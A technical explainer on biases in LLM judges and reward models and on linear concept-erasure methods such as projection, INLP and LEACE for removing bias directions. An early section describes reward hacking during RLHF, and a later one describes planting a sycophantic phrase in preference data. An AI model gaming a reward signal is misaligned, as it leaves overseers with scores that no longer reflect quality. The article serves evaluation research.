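# Does Erasing a Bias Direction Damage a Model's Judgment?

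## Evaluators, their biases and the directions that encode them

Evaluators are models that grade the output of other models. Developers use them when paying people to read every answer would be too slow or expensive. They rank language models, filter training data and supply the scores from which new models learn. An evaluator's grades track the quality of an answer, but they also shift with things that should not matter, such as the answer's length or a remark about who wrote it. In several evaluators, researchers have traced such a bias to a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while turning text into a grade) and then removed that direction. This can make the grading fairer, but it can also remove information the evaluator needs, and the same edit has improved one model and damaged another.

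### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a question, one or two candidate answers and written instructions. It returns a score, often from 1 to 10, or chooses between the answers. Any capable chat model can act as a judge, since the prompt alone sets the task.

A reward model gives each answer a single number, and it does need training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual recipe. Developers take a transformer, the standard network behind language models, and replace the part that produces text with a projection to one number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred one answer of each pair. If R(w) is the score of the preferred answer and R(l) that of the rejected one, training minimises

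−log σ(R(w) − R(l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a gap in scores into a probability. With a gap of 0, the model gives the human choice a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. With a gap of 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The formula has no term for quality, so scoring answers on any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers in the training data lowers the loss. If the people who labelled the pairs tended to pick longer answers, a score that rises with length will lower it too.

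Errors in these grades affect the results that depend on them, including leaderboards, many of which rank models by an LLM judge's verdicts. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a statistical model to GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. In it, the probability that model A beats model B is σ(θ_A − θ_B + b), where θ is a model's ability and b combines the effects of answer order, answer length and the judge's affinity for each contestant. The rankings with and without these corrections had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they order about one pair of models in ten differently. Collecting more verdicts does not close this gap, because more data narrows the error bars without removing the bias from the estimates.

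The errors also spread through training, where they do more damage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a language model to make its answers score as high as possible on a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, attributes the problem to this maximisation. The reward model only estimates what people want, and it is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. As the language model is trained to score higher, its answers become less like those, and a high score comes to mean little. The typical result is repetitive, wordy or mannered text that scores well but that people judge to be poor. Researchers call this reward hacking.

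A bias too weak to change any verdict can still affect training. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models, most of which are language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of text. Under each of four common cues, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts without changing the verdict. Counting wins misses these shifts, but a training run that uses the probability as its reward passes them on to the model being trained.

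### What counts as a scoring bias

A scoring bias is a systematic change in score when only an attribute irrelevant to quality changes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, put this formally. Let T be a transformation that alters the surface of an answer and leaves its facts and its logic intact. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

so that the score s, averaged over many inputs x, stays where it was.

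Bias is systematic, but evaluators also change their verdicts at random. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and found that one current judge, Qwen3.8-27B, changed about 9% of its verdicts on a set of 439 user questions. They therefore count only flips beyond that background rate as bias. Plain mistakes are also distinct from bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the example of an answer which states that the square root of 36 is 7. A judge that picks this answer over the correct one has made an arithmetic error, which need not have been caused by an irrelevant cue.

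Length is the best-known cue. Zhou and colleagues took pairs in which one answer was better and had a language model lengthen the worse one. This turned 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's originally correct verdicts wrong, and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The bias can also run the other way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) held correctness fixed by using school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can grow from about 170 words to nearly 480 and remain correct. An older reward model picked the correct answer over an incorrect one more often when the correct one was wordy. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy, and some concise wrong answers beat long correct ones. Developers had trained these newer models on data curated to discourage a preference for length, and the correction seems to have gone too far. Lukassen and colleagues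 found the same reversal among LLM judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padded answers, while all five of the 2026 judges they tested mark them down.

Claims about an answer's popularity can change a judge's score without consistently moving it toward the majority's view. Xu and colleagues appended notes to answers stating what earlier reviewers had thought. When the note said that a large majority found the answer unhelpful, scores from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. A note saying that most reviewers had liked the answer also lowered scores, by about half a point. Stronger judges may be largely free of this bias, since claimed majorities produced no clear bias in any of the five 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues.

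The effect of the judge's own authorship is harder to isolate. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench and found that a Qwen model tied for first place under its own judgment but came last by consensus. Katoch and colleagues estimate GPT-4's affinity for models from its own provider at 0.41 in the formula above, enough to turn an even contest into one of 60 to 40, though they report no margin of error. Neither result is a clean test, because a judge and a contestant built from the same model may favor the same kinds of answers. The definition requires the answer to stay fixed while only its author changes.

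### Hidden states and directions

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is typically a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the hidden state as a running sum, in which each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. A readout at the end of the model turns a hidden state into a grade. In the reward models that Fein and colleagues studied, the readout computes the score from the final layer's hidden state at the last token.

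Single entries of this vector are seldom informative, since one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for directions, which are fixed combinations of all the entries. The idea became prominent through work on word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall the 2013 observation that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same direction separates male from female in both pairs.

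The dot product measures how much of a direction a hidden state contains. Take a hidden state of only two numbers, h = (2, 1), for a plain answer, and let the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) encode how wordy an answer is. Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives

v · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

Now pad the answer, and suppose the hidden state moves to (2.6, 1.8). The dot product becomes 3.0, one unit more wordiness. If the readout computes the score as the first entry plus half the second, the plain answer gets 2.5 and the padded one 3.5. Padding alone has earned a point, and v is a bias direction for this little evaluator: a direction along which the biasing cue moves it. (The vector v has been chosen so that its own length is 1. Otherwise the dot product would also depend on how long the arrow is.)

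A bias direction can overlap with the direction that encodes correctness. In the same example, suppose the first entry alone encodes correctness, so the correctness direction is (1, 0). Padding raised that entry from 2 to 2.6, although the answer became no more correct. The two directions are not perpendicular (their dot product is 0.6), so moving along one also changes the value along the other. Some overlap is probably unavoidable in real models. According to what Barez and colleagues call the superposition hypothesis, a model encodes far more concepts than its hidden state has entries, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can also drift from one layer to the next.

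Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. In the strong version, every concept a network uses has its own direction; in the weak version, some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version has plenty of support, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept has a direction. Finding a direction also depends on which concept one looks for. In a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves, linear predictors told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "yours" with 99% accuracy. A bias that seems to have no direction may therefore have one under a different description.

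The evidence on scoring biases is partly encouraging. Xu and colleagues found that adding a bias direction to the hidden states of clean inputs reproduced biased scores, and subtracting it from biased inputs brought scores back towards normal. A random direction of equal size had a far smaller effect. The bias can therefore be changed through this direction, though it may not be the only route by which the cue affects the score. Fein and colleagues could reduce biases of length, expressed uncertainty and answer position by removing a direction, but could not do the same for agreement with the user.

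### What removal can cost

The question is how removing a bias direction from an evaluator's hidden states affects its judgment quality, which means its agreement with correct grades. Those grades can come from a checkable solution or from human preferences. Many everyday uses of an evaluator have no correct grades to compare against, so nobody can measure judgment quality directly, even if bias is easy to measure.

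An evaluator's bias and the quality of its judgment can vary separately. An evaluator that gave every answer a 5 would be unbiased but useless. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, both of which picked the better answer in about 83% of ordinary pairs. After the researchers inserted irrelevant cues, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%. General ability is separate from both and covers what the model can do besides grading, such as following instructions, doing arithmetic or writing a coherent paragraph. Editing a judge might harm its writing without harming its grading, or the reverse.

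A bias can even raise accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to answers and found that typed decision models marked the cited answer down. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. Removing this bias would therefore look harmful on a test set that always put the citation on the worse answer, and beneficial on one that always put it on the better answer. Any measure of the damage an edit does depends on how the cue correlates with true quality in the test data.

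The effect also depends on the model. Fein and colleagues removed directions tied to statements of low, medium or high confidence from several reward models, then measured how well each model's highest-scored confidence statement correlated with whether the model had found the right answer. In one model the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39, so the edit made its scores less biased and more informative. In another it fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Statements of confidence in that model had apparently been tied to real knowledge of the answer, and the full-strength edit removed some of that knowledge along with some of the bias.

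An edit can do harm in three ways. The bias direction may also carry legitimate signal, meaning information that helps predict the correct grade. The edit may disturb computation unrelated to the bias, because directions overlap. Or the evaluator may come to rely on another bias instead, the problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) is named after.

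## How a direction is found and removed

To remove a bias from an evaluator's hidden states, a researcher first estimates a direction from examples, then applies a formula that changes every hidden state along that direction. There are several ways to do each step, and they differ in how much else they remove.

### Estimating the direction

The cleanest data are contrast pairs, which are two versions of the same input that differ only in the cue. For length, one version is a plain answer and the other is the same answer with padding. The researcher records the evaluator's hidden state for each version, at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one from the other to cancel whatever the two versions share. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives the estimated direction.

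For many attributes nobody knows how to write the second version. The alternative is to sort existing answers into those that have the cue (z = 1) and those that lack it (z = 0), and take the difference of means,

δ = E[h | z = 1] − E[h | z = 0].

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical treatment of such edits, defines a steering vector this way. On contrast pairs, it equals the average difference between the two members of a pair. On found data, the two groups may differ in more than the cue. For example, if longer answers also tend to be more correct, δ points partly towards correctness.

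A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts z from h. It computes w · h + b and predicts that the cue is present when the result is positive. Training adjusts w and b to make the predictions as good as possible, and the weight vector w then serves as the direction. Researchers have fitted probes to many kinds of models, including reward models.

The difference of means and a probe fitted by least squares generally give different directions, even on the same data. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, x1 and x2, each with variance 1 and with a covariance of 0.5 between them, and the cue covaries only with x1. The difference of means then points along (1, 0), while the probe points along (1, −0.5). x2 alone doesn't help predict the cue, but it shares variation with x1, so subtracting half of x2 cancels some of the variation in x1 that is unrelated to the cue. In general,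 the probe's direction w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and δ is the difference of means.

The probe's vector is better than δ for detecting a cue but worse for removing it. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved that the one direction whose removal prevents linear regression from learning anything about a label is the covariance between the vectors and that label. For a two-valued cue, this covariance is parallel to δ.

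### Why a probe picks up correlated features

A probe can also give weight to features of the main task, even when using them doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that the hidden state splits into separate entries for the concept and the main task, and that the concept entries alone predict the concept without error. They also assume that the main-task entries separate the two classes among the few points closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept entries. Under these assumptions, a probe trained to maximise its margin puts non-zero weight on the main-task entries.

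The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state encodes wordiness and the second encodes correctness, and the training data contains two wordy answers, (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two concise ones, (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first entry classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both entries equally also classifies them correctly, but all four points are now 1.41 from the boundary. Training selects the second probe because its margin is larger, although it is no more accurate than the first.

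The difference of means for these four answers is (4, 0), which has no correctness component. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*: a maximum-margin probe depends only on the outermost points of each class, while a mean depends on all of them. However, a few extreme points can shift a mean, and if wordiness and correctness are correlated across the whole dataset, the difference of means will mix the two. Contrast pairs avoid this mixing because each pair holds correctness fixed.

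### Projection and steering

Orthogonal projection subtracts from each hidden state the part that lies along the direction. With v scaled to length 1 and a strength α,

h′ = h − α (v · h) v.

Setting α = 1 removes the hidden state's entire component along v. A value between 0 and 1 removes part of that component, and α = 2 reverses its sign. In the earlier example, the plain and padded answers had hidden states (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8), with v = (0.6, 0.8). Full projection maps both to (0.8, −0.6). The readout, which adds the first entry and half the second, then gives both a score of 0.5, so padding no longer raises the score. At α = 0.5 the scores are 1.5 and 2.0, so half the bias remains.

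Both scores have also fallen far below their original values of 2.5 and 3.5, because the formula removes everything along v, including the amount that all answers share. That does not affect comparisons, but it would matter to a judge that scores on a fixed scale. Replacing v · h with v · (h − μ), where μ is the average hidden state, avoids the drop.

A partial projection weakens the cue without erasing it. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, note that any projection below full strength can be inverted, so a readout trained afterwards could scale the remaining cue back up. A frozen readout can't adjust in this way, so a half-strength projection halves the cue's effect on it.

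Additive steering shifts every hidden state by the same amount,

h′ = h + αs,

where s is the steering vector and a negative α suppresses the concept. Subtracting v from the two example answers gives scores of 1.5 and 2.5, and the padded answer still leads by a full point. When a linear readout follows directly, a uniform shift changes all scores equally and cannot alter a single comparison. Steering can change comparisons if it is selective, as when Xu and colleagues subtracted a bias direction from biased inputs only. It can also do so in an earlier layer, because the computation that follows is nonlinear and the same shift may affect two answers differently.

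### Iterative nullspace projection

A projection along one probe's weight vector disables that probe, but often another probe can still find the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, projects its weight vector out of the data, trains a new probe on what remains, and continues until no probe beats guessing the majority class. If w1 to wm are the successive weight vectors, scaled to length 1, the final edit is

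P = (I − wm wmᵀ) … (I − w1 w1ᵀ),

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. (The null space in the name is the set of vectors on which a probe's weighted sum is zero.) They tried it on GloVe vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, and labelled words by whether they leaned male or female. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly before the edit. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%.

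The two-entry example shows how repetition can remove too much. The first probe's direction is (1, −0.5), and projecting it out leaves all the data on a line along (1, 2). The cue still covaries with position on that line, so a second round removes the line too, leaving nothing. INLP has deleted x2, which never covaried with the cue, when removing (1, 0) would have been enough.

The damage is worse when the probe has tilted towards the main task. In the example with four answers, the probe weights wordiness a and correctness b equally, and projecting it out sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). A frozen readout that uses only the second entry was unbiased before the edit. Now an answer with wordiness 3 and correctness 1 lands at (1, −1), and the readout marks it as incorrect because it is wordy. Kumar and colleagues proved that this mixing occurs in the first step whenever the tilted probe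 gives the concept entries any weight, and that later projections cannot undo it. Each further projection also shortens the hidden states, so enough projections can remove everything.

The researchers tested the prediction on classifiers that had no bias to remove. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it could not learn to use the concept. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its hidden states. A sound method would not have changed its accuracy. There were four tasks. One was to detect contradictions between sentences, with the presence of negation words as the concept. Two used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, and the fourth used synthetic text. The researchers also varied how often the concept and the correct label agreed in the data given to INLP, starting from 50%, which means no association. On the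 contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every level above 50%. On the tweet tasks, it ended below 60%. On the synthetic text, accuracy fell to chance even without an association, and it did so sooner when the association was stronger.

Stopping early can leave a classifier more biased than it was originally. With 80% agreement in the synthetic data, accuracy first dropped at the seventh projection. By then, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than it moved the original classifier's.

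Shao and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they retrained the classifier after the edit. The classifier had to judge the sentiment of tweets while ignoring whether the author belonged to a group labelled as speakers of African American English. When 80% of the positive tweets came from that group and 80% of the negative ones from the other group, INLP reduced accuracy from 72% to 52%. At 70% and below, it did not reduce accuracy. The bias almost vanished at 80%, but a classifier that is close to guessing would show little bias anyway.

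### Finding the right direction at once

Several methods avoid the repetition by looking for the smallest set of directions that has to go. R-LACE, from Ravfogel and colleagues, sets this up as a game between a predictor θ and a projection P that removes at most k dimensions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ · Phᵢ).

Here ℓ is the predictor's loss on example i. Training adjusts the predictor to lower the total loss and the projection to raise it. For classification, this problem has no closed-form solution, partly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the search harder. R-LACE includes such averages in the search and alternates between small updates to the predictor and to the projection.

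The test used short biographies that BERT, a language model from 2018, had converted into vectors. A linear classifier predicted each person's profession from these vectors with 79.1% accuracy, and gender could be predicted from them with 99% accuracy. Removing one dimension with R-LACE was enough to lower gender accuracy to 52%, about the level of guessing, while profession accuracy fell only to 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to get the same result for gender, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%. The number of dimensions explains only part of this difference, because R-LACE still scored 77.3% on professions when set to remove 100 dimensions.

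Mean projection, from Haghighatkhah and colleagues, needs no training. It uses orthogonal projection to remove the direction v = δ/|δ|, where δ is the difference of means. On the word vectors, this single projection matched what INLP achieved with 10 to 15. INLP scored better on some measures of how well the edited vectors capture word meaning and avoid stereotyped associations, but adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvements, so those gains had little to do with finding gender.

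Spectral removal (SAL), from Shao and colleagues, extends mean projection to concepts with more than two values. It computes the covariance between each entry of h and each value of the concept, uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in h where this covariance is largest, and projects out the top k. For a concept with two values, coded as one number, the two methods are equivalent. In the sentiment task with the 80% association, where INLP's accuracy had collapsed, SAL kept accuracy at 72%. But SAL removed less bias. The gap between the two groups in the share of positive tweets correctly identified fell from 0.40 to 0.18 with SAL and to 0.01 with INLP.

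### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) proves the general result that explains why mean projection works. Hidden states linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of the concept, b + w · h, has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. An earlier definition, in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), instead measures how much information a given family of predictors can extract about the concept. The two definitions agree for cross-entropy.

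Hidden states linearly guard a concept, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept does better than the best constant guess, exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state. The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that a convex loss averaged over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. If the class means are equal, the average predictions are too, so always guessing that shared value does at least as well as the predictor. To prove that equal means are necessary, suppose that a constant guess is optimal for cross-entropy. Then no small change in the predictor's weights can lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to those weights is zero, which forces the class means to be equal.

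Equal means are in turn the same thing as zero covariance with the concept, because

Cov(hᵢ, z) = P(z = 1) × (E[hᵢ | z = 1] − E[hᵢ])

for every entry i of the hidden state. This gives a simple test for any edit of the form h′ = Ph + b: it makes the concept linearly unreadable exactly when P sends the covariance between h and z to zero. For a two-valued cue the condition is Pδ = 0. Additive steering fails the test, since a constant shift leaves every covariance as it was.

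The condition fixes what happens to δ and says nothing about the other directions, so many edits satisfy it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the hidden states least. It minimises

E[|Ph + b − h|²] subject to Cov(Ph + b, z) = 0,

and the solution is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ).

The matrix W whitens the data, which means that it rescales and decorrelates them until every direction has variance 1. Q projects orthogonally onto the whitened covariance with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With a two-valued cue and an invertible Σ, this simplifies to

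r(h) = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

This w is the least-squares probe, so LEACE uses both estimates from the start of this section. The probe's weights determine how much to subtract from each hidden state, and the difference of means gives the direction of the subtraction. The same edit is optimal whichever inner product is used to measure distance, so nobody has to choose which entries of the hidden state matter most.

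In the two-entry example, we assume both entries have mean zero. Orthogonal projection along δ sets x1 to 0. LEACE has w proportional to (1, −0.5) and subtracts x1 − 0.5·x2 from the first entry, leaving 0.5·x2, the best linear estimate of x1 from x2. This value contains no linear information about the cue because x2 has none. The table also includes a frozen readout that computes x1 + x2.

| Edit | Hidden state after the edit | Mean squared change | Frozen readout | Score when (x1, x2) = (2, 1) |
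|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x1, x2) | 0 | x1 + x2 | 3 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x2) | 1 | x2 | 1 |
| LEACE | (0.5·x2, x2) | 0.75 | 1.5·x2 | 1.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 0.75 is the variance of x1 − 0.5·x2, which is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25. LEACE also keeps the score closer to its original value than orthogonal projection does, because 1.5·x2 is the best linear estimate of x1 + x2 once x1 is gone. The two methods still rank any set of answers identically here, since both scores increase with x2 and depend on nothing else. They can rank answers differently if the readout also includes an independent third entry, x3, and sums all three. After orthogonal projection, an answer with x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 scores 1 and loses to an answer with x2 = 0 and x3 = 1.2, which scores 1.2. After LEACE, the first answer scores 1.5 and wins, because the second still scores 1.2.

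These differences arise because the readout is frozen. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that if a linear readout is retrained without regularisation, all projections that remove the same directions give the same predictions, because the retrained weights compensate for the projection's other effects. When the readout is frozen, the choice of projection can change the predictions, and their method, SPLINCE, chooses one that protects information about the task.

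Ordinary projection is sometimes optimal. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that steering in what they call erasure mode, h − (h · s)s, coincides with LEACE when the steering vector s has length 1 and the hidden states have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. In the simplified formula, w = δ if Σ is the identity matrix, so LEACE becomes orthogonal projection along δ. The two edits in the table differ only because of the covariance of 0.5. Real hidden states have many such correlations, so this result for an ideal case does not show that ordinary projection is optimal in practice.

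LEACE has two practical drawbacks. It needs the full covariance matrix Σ, which takes more data to estimate than a difference of means. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each concept and 50,000 for Σ. LEACE can also lengthen a hidden state, which orthogonal projection never does. In the example, it turns (0, 2) into (1, 2). In early trials on some language models, this growth compounded through the layers until the output was no longer a valid number. *LEACE* fixes this by blending in just enough of the SAL projection to keep the total variance from rising.

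### The first tests of LEACE

The original experiments, from 2023, used models that are now old, but they show how well and how badly the method can work. LEACE left linear classifiers unable to predict gender better than chance from BERT's representations of biographies, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The experiment measured fairness by the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, combined across all 28 professions. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

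Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors partly restored accuracy, to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. The gap can return because guardedness is an average over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues noted when they presented INLP that gender may be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among nurses. Similarly, an edit could hide answer length from a linear readout across all answers but leave it readable among the correct ones.

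In a further test, researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's hidden states, one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and still left enough information for a linear classifier to do better than guessing. The results also point to different layers as the place where BERT uses this information, since INLP harmed predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, the harm it caused is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

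The harshest test was concept scrubbing, which erases part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of a language model. Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so the procedure fits LEACE to the first layer, applies it, and runs the edited states forward before fitting the second. The table shows the loss in predicting text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The random edit removes as many dimensions as the part-of-speech edit, and the last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

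| Model | No edit | Random edit | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

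Random edits had almost no effect, so losing a few dimensions is harmless in itself. SAL and LEACE both remove all linear information about parts of speech, so the difference between them, about 1.5 bits for LLaMA 7B, comes from damage to other things, which LEACE does much less of. Even with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than a table of token frequencies. Part of speech is a broad concept that a language model needs almost everywhere, so erasing a narrow cue such as padding should do less damage, though these experiments did not test one.

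### What nonlinear readers can still recover

Linear erasure equalises the means of the groups but not the shapes of their distributions. Suppose that, after an edit, answers with the cue have values of −2 or 2 along some direction, equally often, and answers without it all have 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so no linear predictor of the cue does better than a constant guess. But the squared value still identifies the cue every time, because it is 4 for answers with the cue and 0 for answers without it.

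Nonlinear classifiers can also recover gender in practice. After INLP reduced linear prediction of gender from word vectors to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same vectors, and it predicted gender with 85% accuracy. Accuracy was about 82% after mean projection and above 90% after R-LACE. Removing more directions does not solve the problem. Shao and colleagues removed 30 with SAL, and nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender.

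Some methods try to remove the nonlinear information that linear erasure leaves behind. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the game behind R-LACE to kernels, which let a linear method work on nonlinear combinations of the entries. However, erasing a concept for one kernel often leaves it readable with another. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection that makes the whole distributions of the groups more alike. This projection alone does not guarantee equal means, so the method applies a form of LEACE first. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

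How much the remaining information about the cue matters for an evaluator depends on where the edit is made. If a researcher edits the final hidden state and the readout is linear, answers with and without the cue receive the same average score, because no later nonlinear step can use what remains. The spread of scores can still differ, so one group may pass a fixed threshold more often. If the researcher edits an earlier layer, later nonlinear layers could restore the cue. If a new network can be trained to find the cue after the edit, that shows only that the information is still present. The evaluator's own later layers are frozen, so they restore the bias only if they already compute something that depends on the remaining information.

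## When the bias direction also carries information about quality

A bias direction can overlap with quality because the cue is real evidence of an answer's quality, or because good answers in the data happened to have the cue more often. In either case, erasing the direction can lower accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on how strongly the cue correlates with quality.

### Legitimate signal

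An attribute carries legitimate signal if it still helps predict the correct grade when everything else the evaluator can assess stays the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* has a formal version of this idea. An attribute a is spurious if

E[R | prompt, other attributes, a] = E[R | prompt, other attributes],

where R is the answer's true quality and the averages run over a chosen set of answers. Any other attribute is "structurally relevant".

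A spurious attribute can still correlate with quality. Suppose that 75% of the long answers in a dataset are correct, but only 25% of the short ones are. An evaluator that checks every proof without error learns nothing more from length, but one that cannot follow the proofs should prefer long answers, because length is the best evidence it has. Length is legitimate evidence for this weaker evaluator only on answers like these, and it stops being informative if a model learns to pad its wrong answers.

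The definition also assumes that answers can differ in one attribute and match in all the others, which is not always possible. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the example of exclamation marks, whose number cannot exceed the length of the answer.

### Five cues

Length is partly a legitimate signal of quality, because relevant detail makes an answer both longer and better, while trivia only makes it longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's quality into desirability and information mass, which is roughly how much the answer tells the reader. To separate the two, its experiments included some prompts that asked for verbose answers full of trivia and others that asked for relevant detail. An evaluator that can recognise relevant detail directly gains little from also using the word count. We cannot tell from preference data alone how much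 of length's effect is legitimate, because many different reward functions explain the same human choices equally well.

Hedging is informative if the writer tends to express more doubt when it is wrong and the evaluator cannot check the answer. Both conditions may have held for one reward model that Fein and colleagues edited.

A real source that supports a claim is evidence for it, and some grading instructions count citing one as part of quality. The invented citations that Lukassen and colleagues attached to answers provided no such evidence. An evaluator that can't look up the sources sees the same kind of text in both cases, so how useful a citation is as evidence depends on what share of the citations in the data are real.

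If users are right 80% of the time, agreement with them is evidence that an answer is correct, and an evaluator that cannot solve the problem will do well to prefer answers that agree. Fein and colleagues therefore counted separately how often agreement misled a reward model that had been right and how often it helped one that had been wrong. Flattery can also be a wholly spurious signal. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted a sycophantic phrase in part of a preference dataset, where it became a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred answer. A reward model that relies on such a phrase has learned a pattern in the dataset that is unrelated to the quality of the answers.

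Authorship is the hardest case because good models write good answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that always beats a much weaker model should always prefer its own answer, yet this would have counted as bias under early measures. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated bias from quality by using tasks with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the analysis used cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On 500 mathematics problems, when the two strongest judges preferred their own answer, it was correct 95 to 97% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Authorship predicted correctness well overall but failed when the judge had made a mistake.

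*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controlled for quality in a medical evaluation by comparing how a judge ranked its own answer with how a panel of other judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and they favored answers from their own model family about as much as their own. They were therefore probably responding to a resemblance to their own writing. A direction found from authorship labels would also pick up whatever else distinguishes the judge's answers, including their accuracy.

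### Two sources of covariance

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out what erasure does when the information to be erased is associated with the information to be kept. The researchers studied image embeddings, the vectors that a vision model computes from pictures, and aimed to hide a sensitive attribute while keeping the embeddings useful for a permitted task. For an evaluator, the cue corresponds to the sensitive attribute and quality to the task.

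Let z = 1 if an answer has the cue and y = 1 if it is good, with 0 otherwise. The association is

β = P(y = 1 | z = 1) − P(y = 1 | z = 0).

In the example with long and short answers, β = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the cue and quality are unrelated, β = 0.

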